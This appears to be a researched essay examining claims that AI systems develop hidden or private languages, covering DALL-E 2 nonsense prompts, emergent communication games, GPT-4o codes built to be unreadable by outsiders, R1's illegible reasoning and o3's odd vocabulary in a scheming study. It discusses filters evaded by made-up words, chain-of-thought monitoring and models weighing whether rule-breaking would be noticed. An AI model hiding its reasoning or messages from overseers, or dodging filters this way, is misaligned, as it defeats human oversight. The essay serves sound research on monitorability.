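The test statistic for each string would be the number of its 16 pictures that share the most common label. Counting only birds would be a mistake, because Daras and Dimakis would have found consistent pictures of fish just as impressive. The p-value then follows from the permutation-test formula, with the random strings in place of the shuffles. If Daras and Dimakis had found the phrase by trying 50 strings, the fair comparison would be with the highest count among 50 random strings, with a new set of 50 drawn many times.

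Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, used a similar approach to test whether another image generator, Stable Diffusion, had picked up people's tendency to match "kiki" with spiky shapes and "bouba" with round ones. They showed people pairs of pictures with the two made-up words used to generate them, and asked which word went with which picture. People were right 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba", but only 55% of the time for words drawn at random from a large set with similar sounds, where guessing gives 50%. The general effect was much weaker than the famous example, and even that effect may depend on the test. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, asked two versions of CLIP to label pairs of shapes that differed only in being curved or jagged, and neither consistently labelled them as people do.

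*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. Fraser used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 16 pictures from each of 354 strings, mostly nonsense, and counted how often a picture's nearest match among all 5,664 came from the same string. If the strings had no effect, this would happen about 0.3% of the time. It happened 21% of the time for random pronounceable strings, and 14% even for consonant strings such as "nkblq". The effect was uneven. For half of the 100 pronounceable strings, at most 1 of the 16 pictures matched another from the same string, while for 2 strings all 16 did.

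Fraser excluded those two because they turned out to be real names. "Gopis" are milkmaids in Hindu tradition, and Coxen's fig parrot is an Australian bird. They should still count when judging the DALL-E 2 claim, because accidentally matching an obscure name is one of the ordinary ways for nonsense to produce a consistent picture. This may be why "Apoploe" produced birds.

Two strings in 100 is a rough estimate, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Fraser's measure also relies on CLIP's judgement of similarity rather than on human labels. But it gives some idea of what a search could find by luck:

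| Share of random strings that look consistent | Chance of finding at least one in 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

"A lot of experimentation" could plausibly mean 50 or 100 strings, so one phrase as good as the bird phrase would not be surprising.

Fraser mainly claimed that strings made from suggestive English sounds, such as "cr-" and "-oid", produce more consistent pictures than random strings do. Their average score was higher, at 37%, but many of them contained real words, and the random strings were not matched for this. Seven of the 200 scored perfectly, and Fraser counted three of these as new concepts that the model had built from sound alone. Fraser rejected "crashor" and "groomus" for containing "crash" and "groom", but kept "crashax" and "broomix", which also contain real words.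 Applying the rule consistently would leave only "snudgeoid".

### Later image generators

A consistent picture is also weaker evidence of hidden meaning if other nonsense produces the same one. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) gave the image generator Midjourney 130 prompts that it was unlikely to recognise, including misspellings, web addresses and Finnish words. Ten images kept recurring in response to unrelated prompts, including one of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. If DALL-E 2 had a similar tendency, it could have often produced birds in response to nonsense. If half of those pictures had birds, the chance of eight bird pictures in a row would be 1 in 256 rather than 1 in 100 million.

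This probably isn't the whole explanation for the DALL-E 2 phrases, which produced images of vegetables and bugs as well as birds. The Midjourney images also recurred most clearly when the researchers started every picture from the same random noise. With different noise, the same prompt produced pictures that shared only some motifs.

In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, the software company Weaviate informally tested DALL-E 3. It fed back the phrase "cagama gur gerano", got a fantasy creature, and announced that the secret language still worked. It gave no results for other nonsense phrases, which might also have produced fantasy creatures. Simonen and colleagues note that some commercial systems rewrite prompts before generating anything, so a proper test on a current system would also require knowing what text reached the image model.

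The evidence supports only part of the original claim, that a few nonsense strings, most clearly the bird phrase, had stable associations in DALL-E 2. Nobody showed that such strings kept their meanings from one sentence to another, as the words of a language do, or that the text in the pictures was anything more than bad spelling. The associations still matter in practice because, as both Daras and Dimakis and Millière pointed out, a filter that blocks prompts containing forbidden words will miss a made-up word that produces the same picture.

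## Private languages between AI agents

In 2017, five years before Daras and Dimakis reported a hidden vocabulary in DALL-E 2, the Telegraph ran the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language" (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel declared an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The chatbots had drifted away from English, but the researchers stopped them for an ordinary reason.

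### Facebook's negotiating bots

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks to bargain over a handful of books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed on a split. If they then reported different deals, both scored zero.

The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever led to a higher score. Two copies of the model negotiated with each other, and when the researchers updated both, their wording diverged from human language. One bot produced "i i can i i i everything else", which Kahn translates as "I'll have three, and you have everything else."

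The Facebook bots' score depended only on the deal they reached. eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* explains that they earned no points for sticking to English. When both copies of a bot are changing, odd wording doesn't lower the score as long as the partner's responses change with it. Reinforcement learning may also have shaped the strange vocabulary that OpenAI's o3 model uses when reasoning alone.

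Lewis and colleagues wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and a private language was no use for that, so they made two changes. They froze one of the copies, so that the other had to negotiate with a partner that had learned only from people. They also trained on the human dialogues for one update after every four updates of reinforcement learning. Their paper describing both changes came out in June 2017, weeks before the headlines.

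None of this shows whether the drifted wording meant anything. Kahn treats it as an efficient shorthand, while The Register wrote that the bots were "hardly speaking in a language". Lewis and colleagues reported no test that would decide between these readings. They could have changed the number of repeated words in a message and checked whether the partner's final deal changed to match.

### Success without concepts

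Other researchers were training agents that start with no language and have to develop signals to win a game. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) examined a simple game of this kind. One agent, the sender, gets two pictures of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and is told which is the target. It sends one of 100 symbols to the receiver, which gets the same two pictures in random order and has to pick the target. The trained agents reached 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

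Bouchacourt and Baroni tested whether the symbols had become words for objects such as beavers and bayonets by replacing the pictures with noise. The agents had received each picture as 4,096 numbers from an image-recognition network, so the researchers substituted random numbers. The agents still picked the target 95% of the time, even though the numbers no longer represented any objects.

In a harder version of the game, the sender and receiver got different pictures of the same two things, which should have encouraged general concepts. Agents trained this way scored 83% on their own game and 87% on noise. The noise test was easier in one respect, because both agents received the same random numbers. When both agents received the same pictures, they scored 98%, so removing every object from the input lowered their score by only 11 percentage points.

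Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared which pictures the agents' networks represented as similar. After successful training in the first game, the similarities between pictures in the sender's network correlated at 0.98 with those in the receiver's, but at only 0.33 with those in the original image data. For example, the sender represented two pictures of avocados as very different, but a picture of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone as nearly the same.

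In a further test with 1,000 pairs of noise inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs when the researchers made the other input the target. This suggests that the agents were comparing the two inputs, so a symbol might have meant something like "the one with more of this property". The messages carried information that the receiver used, but a dictionary that translated the symbols as "beaver" and "bayonet" would have been wrong. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), a follow-up that used up to 128 pictures at a time, makes a similar point, that agents can win by turning low-level image details into a short code.

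### Signals that nobody uses

Messages can also look informative when the listener ignores them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, in which a message correlates with what the speaker observes or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes what the listener does. They found positive signalling without positive listening.

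The agents played two-player games in which each player chooses an action and the payoffs depend on both choices. In the smallest version, each agent had two actions and four symbols. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see all of them. Each agent sent one symbol to the other, and then both acted at the same time.

The researchers measured speaker consistency, which is how much an agent's message reduces uncertainty about its own next action. It is zero if the message and action are unrelated and can reach about 0.69 when there are two actions. The agents averaged 0.202, and in one pair the researchers examined, an agent seemed to be announcing its moves.

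Lowe and colleagues then trained agents with a scrambled channel, which replaced every message with a random symbol before the partner received it. What an agent sent could not affect its partner, yet speaker consistency was 0.198. The scrambled channel serves as a null model, and agents with a working channel did no better than this baseline.

A second test changed the message while keeping the game the same, and measured how far the listener's choice of action shifted. In 89.3% of the two-action games, the shift was within 2% of the lowest possible value, which would mean the message made no difference. With eight actions, the figure was 99.9%.

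The correlation arose because the same layers of the network fed both the action and the message. To produce good actions, those layers had to separate situations that called for different actions, so a message based on them tends to vary with the action even if nobody trains it to. Speaker consistency was still 0.171 when the researchers left the message output untrained, but it fell to 0.028 when they gave actions and messages separate networks.

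The listener also had little to gain from the messages, since it could already see every payoff. Facebook's bots couldn't see each other's values, so their messages could provide more useful information. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that this failure is common, but they warn against testing whether messages matter by switching the channel off and seeing whether the agents do worse. Networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so a blank message could hurt performance even if the usual messages contained nothing useful.

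### Topographic similarity and its shuffled baseline

Human languages tend to express similar meanings in similar ways. For example, "red circle" and "red square" share a word because the objects share a colour. Researchers usually look for this structure with topographic similarity, a measure Brighton and Kirby defined in 2006. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) describes it as the correlation of the distances between all pairs of meanings with the distances between the corresponding pairs of messages.

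Suppose an agent's messages are "ba" for a red circle, "bi" for a red square, "da" for a blue circle and "di" for a blue square. The distance between two meanings is the number of properties that differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of letters that differ. The last column of the table shows what happens if the messages for the two squares change places.

| Pair of meanings | Properties that differ | Letters that differ | Letters that differ after the swap |
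|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The original messages score 1, the highest possible correlation, and the swapped ones score −0.5. A permutation test gets the null distribution by shuffling which message goes with which meaning. Four messages can be arranged in only 24 ways, so we can check them all. Eight arrangements score 1 and sixteen score −0.5, for an average of 0.

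The p-value is therefore 8/24, or 0.33, even though the language is perfectly regular. Swapping the two colours, the two shapes or the roles of the two letters leaves it just as regular, so a third of all arrangements are perfectly regular. Four meanings are too few for this test to detect any language. Three colours and three shapes give nine meanings, and only 72 of the 362,880 arrangements are perfectly regular, so the p-value is about 0.0002.

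The average under shuffling isn't always 0 either. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (2021) gives a formula for the average score of random languages when the calculation also compares each meaning with itself. These extra comparisons always match because the distance is zero for both the meaning and its message. With the usual treatment of ties, they raise the average in the four-meaning example from 0 to 0.67. A reported score of 0.67 could therefore be above the chance average or equal to it, depending on whether the researchers included these comparisons.

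The score also depends on how researchers measure the distance between meanings. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) reports that the same languages scored low when the researchers counted how many properties differed, but much higher when they used ordinary geometric distance. Researchers who try several distances and report the best score are more likely to get a high score by chance, as are people who try several spellings of a rabbi's name when searching for Bible codes.

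A significant topographic similarity score also doesn't prove that agents are communicating. The 2018 paper on symbolic and pixel input found positive scores in every setting, with p below 0.01. In one of those settings, similar objects got somewhat similar messages even though the receiver did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that networks tend to produce similar outputs from similar inputs. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) adds that topographic similarity correlates poorly with task success and doesn't reveal which part of a message stands for which concept.

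### Secret languages on Moltbook

Today's language models start out with English and other human languages. Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents could post, opened in late January 2026, and reports soon spread that the agents were planning a secret language. The reported posts proposed such a language or asked for private channels, so they contained no hidden message for another agent to decode.

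People may also have written many of the posts. The head of threat exposure at the security company Wiz told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. Kahn reports that a researcher traced three of the most viral screenshots about private communication. Two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

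In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people had prompted. Most of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and a person who prompted an agent in between would make its posts less regular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (a ratio below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (a ratio above 1).

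Li also compared content from before and after a 44-hour shutdown of the site. When the site came back, owners had to reconnect their agents. Talk of secret languages fell from 0.75% of content to 0.48%, the smallest decline among six viral topics, and Li classified its origin as mixed. This is weak evidence either way, because irregular timing can have technical causes and Li's account of the restart is inconsistent. Li writes in one passage that human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that regularly timed agents did.

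Even an agent that nobody had prompted could have proposed a secret language by imitating its training data. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the Facebook experiment, told Kahn that the result was "an echo of an echo of an echo", because the training data probably included coverage of the 2017 bots.

### Shorthand and invented codes

Other agents do seem to have developed shorthand. In September 2026, the AI company Emergence described agents living in simulated towns. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that people could not understand up to half of the agents' messages. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the agents used the phrase "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn that the town's records would affect their reputations. No one running the experiment had written or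 requested the phrase.

The count is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents could read one another's messages and language models readily repeat phrases they have just read. A slang expert who went through the transcripts compared them to *Finnegans Wake*, but we can't tell from a human reader's confusion whether another agent would understand them. The researchers could test this by giving a message to two new agents, only one of which had seen the town's history, and comparing how well they predicted what the sender did next.

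Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for repeatable experiments on such shorthand. In one scenario, an agent treating a sick alien must get instructions from a doctor, and the patient gets worse if they take too long to communicate. This rewards brevity, so researchers can vary the time pressure and see whether the language changes. They also want to study how new agents learn an existing language, which would help show whether outsiders can decode it.

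In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested whether a receiver could use a sender's description to pick out one of 10 images, a task where guessing succeeds 10% of the time. When the researchers asked only for an ordinary description, OpenAI's GPT-4o invented words almost only when it was limited to a single word. Under that limit, it invented words for 46% of flags, 14% of photographs and 64% of pictures of simple shapes. With two words allowed, it did so for 1% or less. Some of the invented words, such as "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", can be understood without a codebook.

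The researchers also told models to invent a code that an outsider would not understand. The table shows how often different readers identified the right image from GPT-4o's coded messages:

| Reader | Flags | Photographs | Simple shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the sender's codebook | 98% | 97% | 85% |
| GPT-4o with a codebook it made itself | 71% | 60% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, unaware of the code | 53% | 48% | 25% |
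| People, unaware of the code | 31% | Not tested | Not tested |

The sender's codebook clearly helped, so the codes carried information that an outsider partly missed. But they were far from secret, since even the 15 human participants did three times as well as guessing. Hints in the codes may have helped them, as in "Plo Rond Cen", the code for a flag with ovals in the centre.

Carmeli and colleagues conclude that similar models can partly work out each other's codes without sharing them. The reader in the second row did do better than the one in the third, but they differed in more than their codebooks, since only one knew that the message was in code. Testing another reader that knew about the code but had made no codebook would show how much of the gap comes from that knowledge alone.

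## DeepSeek R1's gibberish: a finding that did not replicate

A faulty server may make a model's text unreadable, and this is the most likely explanation for a much-discussed finding about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 writes a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) reported that R1 often filled this text with nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave a perfectly coherent final answer. The result was worrying because people who monitor AI systems hope to catch bad intentions by reading chains of thought.

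Jose tested 14 models. R1's results came from 100 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, with the multiple-choice options removed to make them harder. R1 answered each question three times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each chain of thought, giving higher scores to less readable text. R1 averaged 4.30. One of its chains of thought included the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

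R1's precursor R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ also wrote illegibly, while Anthropic's Claude models were easier to read. Jose linked the problem to outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers regardless of how readable its reasoning is. Larger models trained this way tended to be less legible, and reasoning was less legible on harder questions. Jose concluded that monitoring might fail when people most needed it. The illegible text also seemed useful, because accuracy fell by 53% when Jose cut off the reasoning at a legibility threshold. The abstract mentions steganography, leftover habits and side effects of training as possible explanations, but not a fault in the servers.

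### The same code on another host

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so any company with suitable hardware can run a copy. Jose reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to such companies. In the main R1 run, every request went to a host called Targon. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist had used R1 heavily and usually found its reasoning readable. The researcher thought the paper's examples looked like the "token soup" that badly configured hosts produce.

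In April 2026, nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, described running Jose's code again on the same questions. The first attempt used two hosts, Novita and Azure, but Azure's responses often had no final answer, apparently because they ran out of room. The second attempt used only Novita. That choice came after seeing some results, but the reason for it had nothing to do with legibility. The table compares the Novita run with the stored data from Jose's Targon run:

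| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain of thought from Novita scored above 5. In the paper, 29.4% scored 7 or more. The stored data gave a lower figure, and nostalgebraist could not work out why, but both figures are far above Novita's 0%.

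### Why accuracy matters

The drop in illegibility shows that the hosts differed, but not which one was at fault. Before the re-run, Jose recalled that the hosts returning readable text were those that listed their R1 as quantized, meaning they stored the weights less precisely to save memory. If so, an intact R1 might write gibberish, and the readable text might have come from degraded copies. However, as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita used the same 8-bit precision.

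Accuracy is a better check because it doesn't depend on a host's labels or on anyone's idea of how R1 ought to write. Training had tuned the weights to produce correct answers, so an accidental change to them would usually make the model less accurate. Novita's copy gave fewer wrong answers than Targon's, so Targon's was probably the damaged one, unless Novita was secretly running a better model.

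With about 300 answers from each host, the rise in fully correct answers is small enough to be due to chance. The fall in incorrect answers is about three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so chance is a poor explanation for it.

The difference was largest on questions where Targon's three chains of thought averaged 7 or more for illegibility. On these, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Both hosts had the same questions, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. But Targon would probably also have done better on a second run, because these questions were chosen for their poor first results, which were partly due to chance. Running them again on Targon would show how much of the 30-point gap this accounts for. The comparison across all 100 questions isn't affected by this selection.

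Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than damaged calculations. For instance, R1 will get more questions wrong on a host that cuts off long answers, as Azure's empty answers suggest it does. The best comparison would have been with DeepSeek's own service, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1 there.

### How a server produces gibberish

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. An error in either step can insert a token that should almost never appear. The model then continues from the corrupted text, so one error can lead to others.

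Large companies have had such faults too. ChatGPT produced senseless strings of words in February 2024, and OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces them to an update that caused incorrect calculations on some processor configurations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a server misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. A user who asked a question in English might have seen Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Someone without the server records could have mistaken those characters for a code.

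Jose found that the final answers were coherent, which fits this explanation less well because, according to nostalgebraist, bad hosting can corrupt final answers as well as reasoning. Final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, which leaves less room for errors to build up, but nobody has shown that this is why they were coherent.

Researchers can look for differences between hosts directly. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks which model a host is running by comparing two samples of text, such as one from the host and one from a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) found that several hosts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B varied substantially in how far they departed from a reference copy. Such differences don't prove a fault, because some could come from damage and some from harmless causes, such as how a host formats the conversation before giving it to the model. An accuracy test helps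 to distinguish the two.

### What Jose conceded and still defends

Jose replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing", and accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose wrote that the right precaution would have been to test R1's capabilities on several hosts instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. Jose was unsure what to do with the paper. The abstract on the conference website still lists R1 among the models that often write illegibly.

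Jose scored smaller models trained on R1's outputs at around 3.3, which fitted the claim that larger models are less legible. If those scores are right, R1's corrected score of 2.3 on Novita makes it more legible than the smaller models. A hosting fault could also explain why illegibility rose with difficulty, since harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, which gives errors more chances to appear.

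Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make reasoning harder to read. DeepSeek had reported that R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, and it gave R1 additional training partly to fix this. The odd words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 are a separate matter, and nostalgebraist considers them different in kind from R1's gibberish.

Jose still defends the results suggesting that models get some use out of illegible text. Novita's better accuracy doesn't refute this, because gibberish could be worse than readable reasoning but still better than no reasoning at all. Although nostalgebraist agreed with this point, they suspected, without having tested it, that Targon's gibberish was no better than no reasoning at all.

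Jose had also generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although accuracy rose or fell with legibility on many individual questions. With 100 questions, some of these correlations would appear by chance. To see how many, Jose could shuffle the correct and incorrect labels among each question's answers and count the questions that still show a correlation.

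### Errors by the grader

L. Bernick's *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also reports trouble reproducing the R1 result, and describes the limits of using language models to detect illegible reasoning. Different graders gave inconsistent scores, and Bernick suspected that they were penalising Chinese words that made sense in context. A bilingual reader could follow such text, so it would be wrong to count it as gibberish.

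Some graders penalise a change of language on purpose. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) told their grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to give the lowest legibility score to reasoning entirely in a different language from the question. This suits a measure of monitorability, because a user who asks in English may be unable to monitor reasoning in Chinese. They tested the grader on good chains of thought and on copies they had deliberately damaged, for example by encoding them or rewriting them in a fictional language. The originals scored close to 100%, and the copies with damaged legibility scored between 0% and 50%.

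With this grader, R1 scored 99.2% for legibility on a set of difficult tasks that included GPQA. Emmons and colleagues graded only the reasoning behind correct answers, which would have excluded much of Targon's gibberish, since 42 of the 60 Targon chains of thought that scored 7 or more for illegibility led to wrong answers. But the other 18 accounted for about a tenth of Targon's correct and partially correct answers. If a tenth of the graded texts had scored 50% or less, the average could not have exceeded 95%. The 99.2% score is therefore further evidence that a properly hosted R1 is mostly readable.

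To estimate a grader's false positive rate, researchers need texts they know are readable. People who understand the subject and the languages would read a sample of chains of thought, without seeing the grader's scores, and keep the ones they can follow. The grader would then score these, and any it marks as illegible are false positives. The sample should include whatever might mislead the grader, such as technical notation or coherent Chinese. To measure the effect of Chinese directly, researchers could accurately translate some English sentences into Chinese and see how much the score changes.

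The Novita run provides a rough estimate of the false positive rate. On a quick look, nostalgebraist found none of its chains of thought illegible in any meaningful sense, yet 33% scored 3 or more. One of the three that scored 5 did so partly because its chemical notation might confuse readers. A threshold of 3 would therefore give a false positive rate of about 33%. A threshold of 7 gave no false positives in about 300 texts, so the true rate at that threshold is probably below 1%.

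Researchers can then correct the share of texts that the grader flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula, which in the terms used here is:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The subtraction in the numerator removes the flags the grader would have produced if every text were readable. The division adjusts for the illegible texts it misses. At a threshold of 3, the grader flagged 79.3% of Targon's texts. Assuming it caught every illegible text, the corrected share is (0.793 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 69%. At a threshold of 7, correcting for false positives hardly changes the 20.3% figure. The grader's mistakes therefore explain little of the difference between the hosts, and Jose also judged them a smaller problem than the hosting.

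The correction works badly with a poor grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the bottom of the fraction is small. If a grader flags 80% of illegible texts but also 60% of readable ones, the bottom is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and an error of 5 percentage points in the flagged share changes the answer by 25 points. In one example from Lee and colleagues, even a fairly good grader, with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, needs about 200 human-labelled texts to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

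*CLORE* (2026), a study of more efficient reasoning, averages the judgements of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This should reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but if all three mistake coherent Chinese for gibberish, the average will still be wrong. *CLORE* also has the models estimate the percentage of text that is "illegible or task-irrelevant", so a readable digression could raise the score.

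## The strange vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

The reasoning of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, keeps returning to the same few English words, including "disclaim", "vantage", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade", in places where they make no obvious sense. While working on a chemistry question, for example, o3 wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted" and, a few lines later, "Let's marinade." The gibberish from R1's faulty host, by contrast, was a jumble of unrelated fragments. A server fault would be unlikely to insert the same handful of words repeatedly, so o3's repetition almost certainly comes from the model itself.

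Bronson Schoen and colleagues drew attention to these words in a 2025 study of AI scheming that OpenAI conducted with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Some of the transcripts show o3 considering whether anyone would notice if it broke a rule, so it matters whether people can understand what it writes.

### Far above the base rate

Schoen's team compared how often each word appears in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text, looking for extreme differences. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn reports in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025) that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning on science questions as on the web. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, it was 6,943 times as common. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common. If "marinade" made up one word in a million on the web, it would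 make up about one word in 120 of o3's reasoning on science questions.

Very large ratios can be accidental. A word that makes up one in ten million words on the web will have a ratio of 1,000 if it appears just once in 10,000 words of reasoning, and anyone who checks the whole dictionary will find some words like this. Such accidents can't explain why "marinade" was extremely common in two separate sets of tasks. But its appearances aren't independent. In one set of transcripts, 100 of the 114 appearances of "marinade" were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A test that treated these as 114 separate choices would overstate the evidence, so it is better to compare whole transcripts than single words.

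The frequencies show that o3 has a verbal habit and rule out a null model in which it chooses words as web authors do. But almost any verbal habit would rule out that model, whether or not it meant anything. "Um" is far more common in recorded speech than on the web, and nobody thinks it is a code. Word counts can't show whether "marinade" conveys anything to a reader or, separately, whether o3 makes use of it.

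### What the words might be doing

1a3orn lists six possible explanations and what each would predict. The most worrying is that the words have acquired new meanings that help o3 think. For instance, o3 writes "watchers" for people who might be checking its work. That use is only slightly unusual, but many such shifts could add up to a private language. If this explanation is right, removing the words should badly damage o3's performance. 1a3orn also expects the words of such a language to follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as human languages do, with a few very common words and many rare ones. This would be weak evidence, because hitting typewriter keys at random, including the space bar, produces a similar pattern.

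The words might instead be filler that gives the model more time to compute. A language model does another round of calculation for every token it writes, so "marinade" could help o3 work on the problem regardless of what the word means. Jose, who wrote the R1 paper, favours a similar explanation and expects that removing the words would make performance worse, "though not much worse". Relatedly, 1a3orn suggests that a run of nonsense might push old ideas further back in the text and help o3 break out of a repetitive pattern. If so, the nonsense should come in large blocks, and there should be less of it when a model has tools that give it other ways to break the pattern.

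The odd words could also be leftovers of training that serve no function. Reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including parts that didn't contribute to the success. If o3 happened to repeat "illusions" several times before reaching a correct answer, training would have made both the good reasoning and the repetition a little more likely. If so, removing the words should have little or no effect on o3's performance.

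Deliberate hiding is less plausible because strange words attract attention. A model hiding its intentions would also have more reason to use them in alignment tests than on science questions, yet "marinade" was about a fifth more common on the science questions, although one word isn't enough to rule out hiding. The vocabulary may also have simply drifted, as language does on an isolated island. If so, training a model to write plain English shouldn't reduce its performance. DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for sticking to one language slightly reduced its performance, which is weak evidence against pure drift because mixing languages is a different habit from o3's.

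Different explanations could be true of different words, or of the same word at different times. 1a3orn suggests that a word might begin as a useless leftover and become useful later in training.

### Removing the words

The direct test is to remove the words and see whether o3 gets fewer answers right, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Outsiders would struggle to run it because OpenAI doesn't let users make particular words less likely in the output of its reasoning models. They could do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, but Schoen reports that it does not have the vocabulary.

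A better test than deleting the odd words would be to swap each one for another that o3 uses equally often in its reasoning and that takes up the same number of tokens. As Jose points out, o3 might do worse after a deletion just because training accustomed it to reasoning that contains these words. Researchers would cut the transcript off after the altered passage, have o3 continue from there many times, and compare its accuracy with that of continuations from the original passage.

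| Change to the reasoning | If the words have new meanings | If they are filler | If they are leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the odd words | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Swap them for other odd words | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |
| Swap them for plain words with the proposed meanings | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Replacing the strange words with plain ones tests a particular reading of them. If "watchers" means "graders", then replacing it with "graders" should preserve any accuracy that random swaps lose.

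The experiment would need to be large. If o3 gets about 80% of the questions right and the researchers collect 100 answers for each version, the difference in accuracy between two versions would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The researchers could easily miss the small loss that Jose expects and conclude that the words were useless leftovers. With 10,000 independent answers for each version, the standard error would be about 0.6 points.

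### Asking o3 about its own words

Without that experiment, people have looked for indirect evidence. nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of its own odd words, "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim", and told it to keep going until it had found the meaning. o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle, turning the length of each word into a letter, trying the initials and looking for synonyms. At one point it lapsed into its odd vocabulary and wrote the same 14-word string 14 times in a row, but it did not connect this string to the phrase it was studying. It then went back to the puzzle and tried shifting the initials along the alphabet.

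This is evidence against a language with definitions that o3 can look up and report. It is weaker evidence against the words having a use, because people also follow rules of grammar that they can't state. Schoen objected that o3 might treat words in a user's message differently from words in its own reasoning. nostalgebraist replied that both appeared side by side in the same reasoning when o3 failed to connect them. A positive control would help, because if o3 can't explain what it means by "watchers" either, we learn little from its failure to explain "marinade".

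Another user asked o3 for a sudoku puzzle and scattered some of o3's own odd words through the request, such as "disclaim marinade disclaim illusions". o3 made the puzzle and apparently ignored the words. When the user replaced them with other words, such as "glitch quantum glitch syntax", o3 remarked on the phrase and treated it as a stylistic choice. The user suggested that o3 might treat its own odd words as padding.

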